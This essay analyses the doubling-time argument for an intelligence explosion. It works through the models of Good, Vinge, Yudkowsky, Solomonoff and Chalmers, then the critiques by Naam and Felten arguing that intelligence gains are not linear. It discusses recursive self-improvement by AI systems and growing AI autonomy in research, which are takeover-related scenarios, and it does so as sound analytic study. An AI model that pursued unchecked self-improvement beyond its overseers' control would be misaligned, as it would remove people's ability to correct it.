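# The doubling-time argument for an intelligence explosion, and the case that intelligence gains are not linear

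## Background: self-improving machines and the shapes of growth

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that happens because AI systems contribute to the research behind their own successors. This contribution is called recursive self-improvement, whether people still do nearly all the research or none of it. The doubling-time argument says recursive self-improvement can lead to an explosion because, once AI systems do AI research, each doubling of their speed or intelligence shortens the time to the next, and progress becomes extremely fast within a few years. Critics answer that intelligence gets harder to raise as it increases, that nobody has a natural unit for measuring when it has doubled, and that greater intelligence cannot speed up some steps of research.

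### Good's explosion and Vinge's shorter timescale

The statistician Irving John Good named the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

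Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that beats every person at every intellectual task. Machine design is one of those tasks, so such a machine could design a better one. An explosion also requires each new machine to improve on the last by enough to keep the series going, and Good wrote little about how hard that would be. He came closest in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good thought it "fairly probable" that an ultraintelligent machine could be built for double the cost of one with human intelligence. This amounts to a guess that intelligence is cheap to raise once a machine has reached the human level, and Good offered no calculation for it.

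In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, expected progress to go much faster once greater-than-human intelligence was driving it. He saw no reason why that progress should not include "still more intelligent entities -- on a still-shorter time scale". He drew an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests ideas by trying them out in the world, while people can run a "what if" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines able to run such simulations faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and people. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and later Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave explicit schedules in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

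Vinge described the outcome as "an exponential runaway", which may understate it. If each step multiplies ability by the same factor and the length of a step shrinks towards zero, ability grows faster than any exponential. If the steps shrink only to some minimum length, growth becomes close to exponential again, but at a faster rate than at the start.

### Four shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so its doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current pace, stays constant. In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising without limit, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Some of these curves stay finite at every date, while others go to infinity at a particular date, which is called singular growth.

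Exponential growth can be slower than its reputation suggests. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) calculates that intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty. Most accounts of an intelligence explosion therefore assume faster growth.

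In the table, four quantities start at 2 and reach 4 after one year, and then they part company.

| Shape | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 1.9 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Length of the first four doublings, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 4 | 5.8 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| Exponential | 2 | 4 | 7.5 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Faster than exponential, no end date | 2 | 4 | 13 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 | 1, 0.58, 0.42, 0.32 |
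| Singular | 2 | 4 | 40 | infinite | – | – | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |

The singular curve has reached only 40 by year 1.9, then grows without limit in the last few weeks. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into two years (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 2). Shrinking doubling times don't prove that a curve has a finite end date, however. The doublings of the curve without an end date also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total length eventually passes any limit. A thousand of them take about ten years, and a million take about twenty.

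The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same point with monthly figures. Suppose some measure of intelligence grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this pattern, if it continued, would not reach infinity in finite time, though readers of the economics-inspired literature might think it would.

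Most recent models fold these shapes into a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is some measure of AI ability, dA/dt is the rate at which A is rising, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, p, determines how strongly the pace of improvement depends on the current level of ability. When A doubles, the pace increases by a factor of 2^p. Each doubling also requires twice as large an increase in A as the one before, so it takes 2/2^p = 2^(1−p) times as long.

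The shape of growth depends on whether p is below, at or above 1. When p is exactly 1, each doubling covers twice the distance of the last at twice the pace, so every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. When p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. With p at one half, each takes about 1.4 times as long as its predecessor and A grows roughly as the square of time; with p at 0, the pace does not depend on A at all, and growth is linear. A keeps growing in all these cases, but it never becomes infinite in a finite time. When p is above 1, the doublings shorten by a constant ratio and growth is singular. The singular row of the table has p equal to 2, but a value barely above 1 has the same result, more slowly. At 1.1, each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the last, and the whole infinite series takes about fifteen times as long as the first doubling.

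(A warning about letters: Ord writes this exponent as r, which other papers use for the return to research, a different number.)

In this family of equations, any p above 1 produces an end date, so no curve can outgrow every exponential without having one. Ord shows that this comes from using a simple power of A, and that a more general test exists. If the pace of improvement is any function f(A), a small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives either a finite total, which means there is an end date, or an infinite one, which means there isn't. The total is finite for f(A) = A² but infinite for f(A) = A log A, even though A still outgrows every exponential in the second case. In Ord's example, A log A could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because they learn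 a little from one another's work. Ord concedes that the range of such functions is narrow as long as improvement is continuous, since raising the logarithm to any power above 1 brings the end date back.

Hardly anyone who uses a growth model that reaches infinity expects that to happen. Ord is "not sure whether anyone working in this field believes this will actually happen", and users typically expect the model to stop matching reality before its end date. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) take the possibility of an explosion very seriously in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but they also write that such models "break down in the limit". Growth is limited because some problems can't be solved until others are, and hardware can run only so fast.

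A well-known precedent is the hyperbola, the standard singular curve, that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population in 1960. As Thorstad recounts, the fit put infinite population in 2026. That prediction has failed. Population grew very fast, from 1.6 billion people in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but growth then slowed, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that a stretch of accelerating growth is poor evidence for more of it. Ord would answer that a hyperbola may fit for only a short time and still fit over an enormous range of ability, if the ceiling is high. Both can be right. An absurd end point does not refute a singular model, but we can't use the model to work out how many doublings happen before it fails, which is the number that matters most.

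### Speed, number and quality

The equation does not specify what A is. It could be how fast a system thinks, how many copies of it a fixed stock of chips can run, or how good its thinking is. Better thinking might solve problems that no amount of the old thinking would have solved. Katja Grace, in notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares these options to a better baker, who may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes.

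Speed and number both have obvious units. A system has doubled in speed if it finishes in one hour what used to take it two. Chan and colleagues measure number by the equivalent count of human researchers. They estimate that OpenAI's chips produce around 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models produce). On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the daily output by this figure gives the equivalent of some 20 million researchers, and the paper allows a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes AI systems that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than current ones. The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025), which presented its own estimate as a speculative back-of-the-envelope calculation.

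Doubling the speed of workers can have a different effect from doubling their number. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 5*, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner than one would. Extra copies help when the work can be split into parts.

Gains in the quality of intelligence are difficult to count. Grace finds it "not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor", particularly as a system can improve in several ways at once. Vinge had earlier separated quality from speed by imagining a dog's mind run very fast and asking, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Vinge called a human-level mind that merely runs fast weak superhumanity. Speed alone may not produce strong superhumanity, which requires a qualitatively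 better mind.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) reports a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt about what a millionfold improvement in AI software would amount to. It might mean a thousand times more copies, each thinking four times faster and also significantly more capable. The extra copies and speed account for a factor of 4,000, which leaves a factor of 250 for capability if the parts simply multiply. But the estimate describes capability by comparison with human experts. The gap between each AI researcher and the top human expert would be about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one. The arithmetic doesn't explain why a factor of 250 should correspond to three such gaps rather than one or ten.

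Many models avoid the problem by letting A stand for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good system. Efficiency gains also lower prices, as does better hardware. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports a September 2026 finding that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. But models that define A this way are no longer about intelligence. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making better minds.

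### How AI research works today

A frontier AI company employs thousands of researchers. They think of a change to how a model learns, write the code, test it in experiments, and use the results to decide what to try next. Small experiments use little computing power, but their results may not hold at full scale. The changes that work go into a large training run, in which a new model learns from a vast amount of data. According to Chan and colleagues, this run can currently take three months or more. Further training can then improve the same model without starting again. The work requires people's time, data and computing power, and the same chips could be used for experiments, training, or running AI systems that do research.

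AI contributes to nearly every step, but more to some than to others. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, deciding which ideas come next). By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. It could match or outperform skilled people at running experiments that someone else had specified. People kept the larger advantage in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. AI's share of the work is growing. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which the proportion of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

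AI improvement becomes a feedback loop when each new model helps build the next one. The model can help by improving chips or by improving software, meaning algorithms, code and training data. Better chips take years of manufacturing and construction, while better software can be used in research almost at once, so most of the debate concerns software alone, with the stock of chips roughly fixed. Faster labour still doesn't speed up every step of software research. If an AI system writes code ten times faster, a three-month training run still takes three months unless the system also finds a way to train the model in less time.

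## The doubling-time argument, step by step

The best-known version of the argument is only a few lines long and comes from "Staring into the Singularity", an online essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He announced the essay in a mailing-list post, *Sites* (1996), and released a revised version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, in 2001. Ray Solomonoff had already published a fuller model of the same loop in 1985, with two equations and a price for the machines.

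### Two years, one year, six months

Yudkowsky starts by observing that computing speed doubles every two years, in a passage quoted in Laurel Papworth's blog post *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005). He then changes the unit twice, first to two years "of work", because chips get faster only when engineers make them faster, and then to two "subjective years of work", meaning two years as the engineers experience them. With human engineers, neither change makes any difference. But if the engineers are AI systems as capable as people, running on the chips they design, then doubling the chips' speed makes the engineers think twice as fast.

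The first doubling takes two calendar years, just as it would with people. The AI engineers then get through the next two years' work in one calendar year, the two after that in six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 4 years

The calendar time left before speed becomes infinite always equals the length of the doubling just finished. After ten doublings, the engineers have done twenty years' work and think 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and about a day and a half remains. Each doubling still takes two years by their own clocks, so their speed grows exponentially in subjective time, even though it becomes infinite at a finite calendar date.

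In this series the engineers keep working at their old speed until a whole doubling is complete, and only then move to the new chips. If each small gain goes back into the work at once, the end comes sooner. Write s for the engineers' speed, with 1 as the human level. Speed grows at a continuous rate of (ln 2)/2, or about 35 per cent, per subjective year, and s subjective years pass in each calendar year. Multiplying the two gives

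ds/dt = ((ln 2)/2) × s²

which is the growth equation from the background section with a growth exponent of 2. Its solution is s = 1/(1 − (ln 2)t/2), and this becomes infinite at t = 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years. The first doubling now takes 1.44 years, the second 0.72 and the third 0.36. Engineers who upgraded after every 10 per cent gain would fall in between, at about three years. If they waited for a fourfold gain each time, they would need five years and four months.

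### The date of 2021

In the essay, Yudkowsky also calculated a date from the computing speeds of the day, the doubling time and an estimate of the human brain's raw processing power, and found that "the numbers match in: 2021". The natural reading is that ordinary progress by people would give computers the brain's raw power in 2021, and that the four-year series would start then and finish in 2025. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, instead took 2021 as Yudkowsky's date for the singularity itself. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, quoted another passage of the essay, which put human-equivalent computers at around 2035.

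All of these dates come from extending a hardware trend, on the assumption that a machine with the brain's processing power will also have the brain's abilities, or will get them so soon afterward that the delay doesn't matter. Chalmers thought hardware trends were a poor guide because he saw finding the right algorithms as the biggest bottleneck, and nobody had come close to finding them.

No AI system could take over chip research from people by the end of 2021, and computing speed did not go to infinity in 2025. Chalmers notes that by 2010 the web version of the essay was already labeled "obsolete", and that Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the estimate or the argument from hardware trends. On his own website, Yudkowsky calls everything he dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete" and says the kind of singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law, the long-running tendency of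 the number of transistors on a chip to double every couple of years.

Hanson had called the series the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. Yudkowsky (1998), replying the same day, said he had meant it as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He saw no justification for assuming that a fixed doubling time would continue forever, or that AI systems would have exactly the same abilities as people. But he defended the series as a "least-case argument", since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in intelligence beyond speed. Hanson (1998) answered in a second post that the scenario might be far too optimistic in other ways, in which case it could not serve as a lower bound. This seems right, because a scenario that leaves out some sources of acceleration can still overestimate the speed of progress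 if its other assumptions are too optimistic.

In 2001 a reader, Charles Hixson, started the series from that year's eighteen-month doubling time and calculated that the curve would go vertical in March 2004. Yudkowsky (2001) replied that the series was "a metaphor, not a projection" and could begin only once human-equivalent AI researchers existed. He expected the curve to go vertical a couple of weeks after that, rather than a couple of years, because such a system could also improve its own software and take over more hardware.

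### Solomonoff's two equations

Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field, wanted to know how long it would take to get from one machine with human-level problem-solving ability to a machine with many times the capacity of all the world's computer scientists. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put the number of people behind the advance of computer science at several thousand at most. He thought that ten years or so would be enough to build ten thousand copies of the first human-level machine, which would roughly match that community. From then on he used two equations:

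dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, including both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both are scaled to start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community.

In the first equation, the community grows by the amount of money spent multiplied by how much each unit of money buys. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set the constant of proportionality, A, so that a community of the original size halves the cost of computing every four years, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733. A community twice as large would halve the cost every two years.

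To combine them, differentiate the first equation and use the second to replace the growth of x. The result is an equation in c alone:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, the c² term dominates, so the growth exponent is 2, as in the continuous form of Yudkowsky's series. For any positive R, c becomes infinite at a finite date. Solomonoff calculates that this takes 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Integrating his equation directly gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38, so he seems to have made a small error, but it doesn't affect the argument.

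The wait depends less on spending than one might expect. Spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long, because the human researchers keep halving the price every four years whether or not anyone buys many machines.

Solomonoff used the middle case for his estimate. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion. If the price halves every four years, it falls by a factor of about a thousand in forty years, so the same machines would cost about 100 million dollars in 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on makes R equal to 0.1 and puts the infinity around 2036. The table shows the values his equation gives for this case.

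| Years from the start | Size of research community (c) | Computing power per dollar (x) | Time to halve the cost of computing, at the current pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5.3 | 2 | 3.6 | 2 years |
| 8.1 | 4 | 14 | 1 year |
| 9.6 | 8 | 56 | 6 months |
| 10.3 | 16 | 222 | 3 months |
| 10.9 | 100 | about 8,700 | 15 days |
| 11.0 | infinite | infinite | – |

The first doubling of the community takes nearly half of the eleven years. The community grows from 16 to 100 in about seven months, and all growth beyond 100 happens in the last six weeks.

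Solomonoff did not believe the bottom row, because infinities in science, he wrote, usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations" as the infinite point approaches. He expected the trouble to come from the assumption that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. Costs had kept falling only because radically new technologies kept arriving, first vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits. He could foresee enough new technology to cut costs by several more orders of magnitude, but beyond that, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He did think growth by a factor of at least 100 within the eleven years was very likely. To convey what a community a hundred times larger would mean, he asked readers to imagine the previous century's new science and technology, from relativity and aeroplanes to fusion bombs and digital computers,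 arriving in a single year.

By the time the paper went to press, he doubted two of his inputs. The price of brain-equivalent hardware might be three to ten times higher than he had guessed. If the price halved every four years, a tenfold error would delay the start by about thirteen years. But he thought he had overestimated the size of the machine needed to match the whole community by at least the same factor, and probably by much more. He expected the two corrections to partly cancel.

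### Chalmers's speed explosion

Chalmers called this kind of process a "speed explosion" and distinguished it from the intelligence explosion that Good had described. Suppose processing speed doubles every two years indefinitely, and human-level AI systems take over the design of processors. Faster processors make these AI designers faster, so the design cycle keeps shortening towards a limit point.

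Chalmers credits the argument to Solomonoff and quotes Yudkowsky's series as a succinct version of it. The name fits Yudkowsky's version better, because in Solomonoff's equations money buys more artificial researchers without any of them having to think faster. Chalmers calls this a "population explosion" in a footnote.

He calls speed and intelligence explosions "logically independent of each other", since machines could get faster without limit and be no more intelligent, or get steadily more intelligent while each generation took as long as the last. He also considers a case that combines the two, in which a machine can produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent within two subjective years, and every successor can do the same. Infinitely many generations would then fit into four calendar years, and both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level.

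The four years in that example come entirely from the doubling of speed. After ten generations the machines are 1,024 times as fast but only about 2.6 times as intelligent, on whatever scale makes a 10 per cent gain meaningful. If speed stayed fixed, intelligence would grow by 10 per cent every two years and take about fourteen and a half years to double. If greater intelligence also shortened the work, the process would finish sooner.

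Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out the infinite version. He argues that both speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human level in a fairly short time before hitting physical limits, since human processing is unlikely to be anywhere near those limits.

### Five premises

All three versions depend on assumptions that are easy to miss because the arithmetic is so simple. In Yudkowsky's series, the length of each doubling is the research effort it needs divided by the pace of research:

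2/1, 2/2, 2/4, 2/8, ...

The effort is measured in years of work at human speed, and the pace is a multiple of the human pace. Four of the premises below each determine part of this list of fractions, and the fifth connects the list to intelligence.

1. Every doubling costs the same research effort. This is why the top of each fraction is always 2. Solomonoff makes the same assumption by keeping A constant, so that every halving of the cost of computing takes four years' work by a community of the original size. If each doubling needed half as much work again as the one before, the fractions would be 2/1, 3/2, 4.5/4 and so on, and the series would take eight years instead of four. If each needed twice as much work, every doubling would take two years and the acceleration would vanish.

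2. Effort scales fully with speed. The bottom of the fraction doubles each time because engineers who think twice as fast are supposed to get twice as much research done. If they got only one and a half times as much done, the doublings would take 2, 1.33 and 0.89 years, and the total would be six. Solomonoff suspected an error in the other direction. He thought that multiplying a machine's capacity by n would multiply its scientific output by much more than n, because the parts of one large machine can share ideas far more fully than separate scientists can by talking. A pace that rose two and a half times with each doubling would bring the total down to three years and four months. The premise also needs a clear starting point. Yudkowsky described the two-year doubling time as the work of "constant, unenhanced minds", but Damien Sullivan (1998), in the same mailing-list discussion, pointed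 out that engineers already use each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next. Some of the feedback is therefore already in the two-year figure. Hanson asked whose computing power was supposed to set the pace, that of chip research alone or that of all humanity, and he found neither answer easy to square with history.

3. Nothing else in research holds the loop back. The series divides the whole two years by the engineers' speed, as if a chip were made of nothing but thought. Suppose instead that a tenth of the time goes on something that faster thinking leaves unchanged, such as waiting for a factory or an experiment. Each doubling then consists of 1.8 years that shrink and 0.2 years that don't. The doublings take 2, 1.1, 0.65 and 0.425 years, and they level off at 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. There is no end date any more, although speed eventually grows 32-fold every year.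 Yudkowsky himself later guessed, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, that giving Intel's engineers much faster or slower computers would change an eighteen-month doubling time by only a month or so. Solomonoff's equations do contain one outside input, money, but they hold it steady and let it buy more computing each year without any delay for building the machines.

4. The round trip can shrink without limit. An infinite sum needs infinitely many doublings, so a complete cycle of designing a better machine, building it and putting it to work must be able to take less than any length of time you care to name. This could fail even if every step speeds up at first. Chalmers's combined example shows how soon it becomes a strain. The machines first become more than a hundred times as intelligent as their starting level in the forty-ninth generation, and they have to produce that generation in about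 a fifth of a microsecond, in which light travels less than 70 metres. A more modest floor has a large effect too. If no cycle can take less than a month, Yudkowsky's engineers are 64 times as fast after four years instead of infinitely fast, and their speed then doubles every month.

5. Faster means more intelligent. This one doesn't appear in the fractions at all. The series is about speed from beginning to end, and a conclusion about intelligence needs some rule for turning one into the other. Without a rule, ten doublings produce a human-level mind that does a year's thinking in under nine hours, which is what Vinge called weak superhumanity. Chalmers explicitly refuses to count extra speed as extra intelligence, which is why he has to add the 10 per cent per generation as a separate assumption. His own argument for an intelligence explosion replaces speed with a different premise, that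 more intelligent machines are proportionately better at designing intelligent machines.

If each doubling needs g times the effort of the one before and multiplies the pace of research by h, then each takes g/h times as long as the last. The first two premises therefore affect the total time only through this ratio. The total is 2/(1 − g/h) years, as long as g is smaller than h. Yudkowsky's series has g = 1 and h = 2, which gives four years. Raising g to 1.5 gives eight years, and lowering h to 1.5 instead gives six. With both changes, the total is no longer finite, because every doubling takes two years, as it did with human engineers, even though the AI engineers keep getting faster.

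The third and fourth premises leave no such room, because any fixed delay in the cycle, however short, removes the end date. But growth would still be exponential, and it can be very fast. If the shortest possible cycle were one day, speed would grow more than a hundredfold every week, and the process would reach physical limits within months of far surpassing the human level. If the shortest cycle were a year, the same engineers would need ten years for a thousandfold gain.

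## The objection that raising intelligence is not a linear problem

Yudkowsky's series assumes that every doubling takes the same research effort, however capable the engineers already are. Several computer scientists and at least one novelist have disputed this premise. In many computational problems, the work grows faster than the size of the problem. If designing minds is like that, each doubling takes more effort than the last, and progress speeds up only if the researchers' abilities grow faster than the effort required.

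### Naam's N-squared problem

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014), the science fiction writer Ramez Naam responded to Vinge's prediction that ever more intelligent machines would arrive on an ever shorter timescale. He thought this "almost certainly wrong" because "most real-world problems don't scale linearly". His example was computational chemistry. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, and a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did then, but simulating how a drug behaves in the body is still hard. Modeling a molecule exactly requires solving the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, which becomes impractical beyond a few electrons. Chemists therefore use approximations. Even with the fastest and least accurate of these, the computation grows with the square of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large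 takes at least four times the computing.

Naam supposes that designing intelligence is an N² problem too. An AI system twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor 40 per cent more intelligent than itself. That successor could design a system only 19 per cent more intelligent than itself, and intelligence would eventually level off at twice that of the first system.

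In the original version of the essay, which the essayist Gwern Branwen quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Naam wrote that the successor would be only 70 per cent as intelligent as its maker. Both this figure and the corrected one come from the square root of 2, which is about 1.41. Naam first divided by it, which gives 0.71, and later multiplied by it. The 70 per cent figure makes no sense because, as Gwern points out, a system that can copy itself can always produce a successor as intelligent as itself.

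In a follow-up post, Naam gave the rule behind the numbers. He defined intelligence as the ability to do AI research and development, and assumed that a designer of intelligence 1 can build a system of intelligence 2. If level I costs I² units of effort, level 2 costs 4 units, so a designer of intelligence 1 must have 4 units to spend. A designer of intelligence I gets I times as much done and has 4I. The best it can build is the level whose square equals 4I:

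next I = √(4I) = 2√I

Starting with the first AI system, the levels are 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67, 3.83 and so on, approaching a limit of 4. A designer at level 4 has 16 units of effort, and building another level 4 system takes exactly 16.

Paul Baumbart, a reader of Naam's blog, charted the same process for several degrees of difficulty. Naam concluded that there is no takeoff unless creating intelligence scales "linearly or very close to linearly". But the limit on intelligence varies widely as the scaling gets close to linear. If the difficulty of creating intelligence of level I is I^n, the limit is 2^(n/(n−1)), which is 2.8 for an exponent of 3, 4 for an exponent of 2, 8 for an exponent of 1.5 and 2,048 for an exponent of 1.1.

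Level 1 in this calculation is the whole human team that built the first system, so even with quadratic difficulty, the series ends with a system four times as good at AI research as that team. Gwern objects on similar grounds to Naam's original remark that the series never reaches "escape velocity". Neither Good nor Vinge required intelligence to rise forever, and it could stop rising and still end up well above the human level.

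### Where the ceiling comes from

The limit of 4 depends on Naam's assumption that each designer starts from nothing, with an amount of effort set only by its own ability. The designer at level 3.67 has 14.7 units of effort and uses 13.5 of them getting back to its own level. This assumption suits chemistry better than research, because simulating a small molecule does little to help with a larger one, so a chemist has to do the full calculation each time. AI companies do train new models from scratch, but researchers don't have to rediscover the algorithms that worked last time.

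Suppose instead that each designer builds on its predecessors' work. Getting from 1 to 2 then takes 4 − 1 = 3 units, so a designer of intelligence I adds 3I units to the work already done. The levels become 2, 3.16, 4.41, 5.72 and 7.06. Although difficulty is still quadratic, the levels no longer have a ceiling, and the gain per generation approaches 1.5.

The same idea works for continuous improvement. Let the difficulty function, D(I), be the total research effort needed to reach intelligence level I from the starting point. Its slope, D′(I), is the price of the next small gain. Because intelligence here means research ability, effort accumulates at a rate of I, and dividing that rate by the price gives the pace of improvement:

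dI/dt = I/D′(I)

The table applies this equation to four difficulty functions. Intelligence starts at 1 in each row, and the first doubling takes one year.

| D(I) grows in proportion to | Effort for each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the first four doublings, in years | Intelligence after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| log I | the same | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | infinite after two years |
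| I | twice as much | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1,024 |
| I² | four times as much | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 11 |
| e^I | 10 times as much, then 62 times, and so on | 1, 4.8, 138, about 195,000 | 4.7 |

With logarithmic difficulty, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's series. With linear difficulty, the doubling time stays constant. With quadratic difficulty, the doubling time itself doubles each time, because the work quadruples while the researchers become only twice as productive. With exponential difficulty, progress nearly stops after two or three doublings.

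More generally, if D grows as I^n, each doubling takes 2^(n−1) times as long as the one before. Doubling times shrink only when n is below 1, so the doubling-time argument requires difficulty to grow more slowly than linearly. Naam was too pessimistic about the ceiling but, in one respect, too generous about the condition for a takeoff, because linear difficulty gives exponential growth, which may be very fast, but not Vinge's ever shorter timescale. These thresholds assume that doubling intelligence doubles the pace of research. If it quadrupled the pace, as Solomonoff's remarks about large machines might suggest, even quadratic difficulty would produce a constant doubling time.

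Self-improvement has many possible outcomes between an explosion and a standstill, including sustained improvement that never accelerates. *Why AI may not foom* quotes Yudkowsky, who expected self-improvement to "either peter out rapidly" or "go FOOM", meaning explode. Under quadratic difficulty, however, intelligence rises at a steady rate, tenfold in nine years and a hundredfold in ninety-nine.

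The length of the first doubling also matters. If it took a week instead of a year, five doublings would fit into 31 weeks even with quadratic difficulty, and the system would end up 32 times as good at research as it began. To people living through the first few months, this could look very much like an explosion, even though the process was slowing. The tenth doubling alone would take almost ten years.

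### Two meanings of "linear"

Naam calls a problem linear if a mind twice as intelligent takes twice as much total effort to create. In Yudkowsky's series, each doubling takes the same effort. Someone could call this linear too, because total effort rises in proportion to the number of doublings, but in Naam's terms the difficulty is logarithmic.

Assuming that every doubling of intelligence takes the same effort is easy to confuse with assuming linear difficulty, where total effort is proportional to intelligence, but the totals are very different. If the first doubling takes one unit of effort, raising intelligence from 1 to 1,024 takes ten units under the first assumption and 1,023 under the second. A critic may therefore find linear difficulty optimistic, while a defender finds it too pessimistic.

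The exponent in a difficulty function also has no meaning until someone chooses a scale for intelligence. The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten explains in a post in Freedom to Tinker's *Archives for January 2018* (2018) that anyone can turn a measure that grows linearly into one that grows exponentially by exponentiating it, and can turn it back by taking logarithms.

Naam's follow-up post does specify a scale, on which a score of 2 means twice the ability to do AI research. If we squared these scores to make a new scale, quadratic difficulty would become linear. But a doubling on the new scale would speed up research by a factor of only 1.4, so every improvement would arrive on the same date as before. Changing the scale can't produce or prevent an explosion, but it can mislead people who adjust the difficulty function but not the pace of research.

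### Felten's almost linear growth

Felten's series on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) began with *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. He ruled out growth that literally becomes infinite, and argued that "virtually nothing in the natural or human world" grows faster than exponentially over time. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a comment, writing that human population growth had risen from 0.001 per cent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 per cent. He accepted that limits must eventually stop such a trend, but asked whether economic growth might reach 10 or 100 per cent a year first. The population record refutes Felten's general claim, although the acceleration did not last.

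Felten's second post for Princeton CITP turned to Good's statement that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. What if a large increase in a machine's intelligence makes it only slightly better at designing other machines? Felten supposed that the pace of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence:

dI/dt = k log I

A logarithm changes so slowly that intelligence, I, is roughly k × t × log I after a long time t. Log I is then close to log t, so intelligence grows like t log t, which Felten calls "barely more than linear".

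This growth is slow. If intelligence rises by one unit a year when it stands at 2, it rises by ten units a year at 1,024 and by twenty at about a million. Getting from 2 to 1,024 takes about 125 years, and getting from there to a million takes roughly another 57,000 years. This is only a little better than quadratic difficulty, under which the pace never rises.

Naam assumed that intelligence gets harder to increase, while Felten assumed that designers' research output grows more slowly than their intelligence. Felten's assumption can't apply on Naam's scale, where twice the intelligence means twice the research by definition, so it has to refer to some other measure, such as computing power or a test score. His model was computer chess, in which exponential improvements in computers and algorithms had produced only steady gains in playing strength. He thought it "very plausible" that machine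 design has similar diminishing returns, but admitted that nobody can know for sure.

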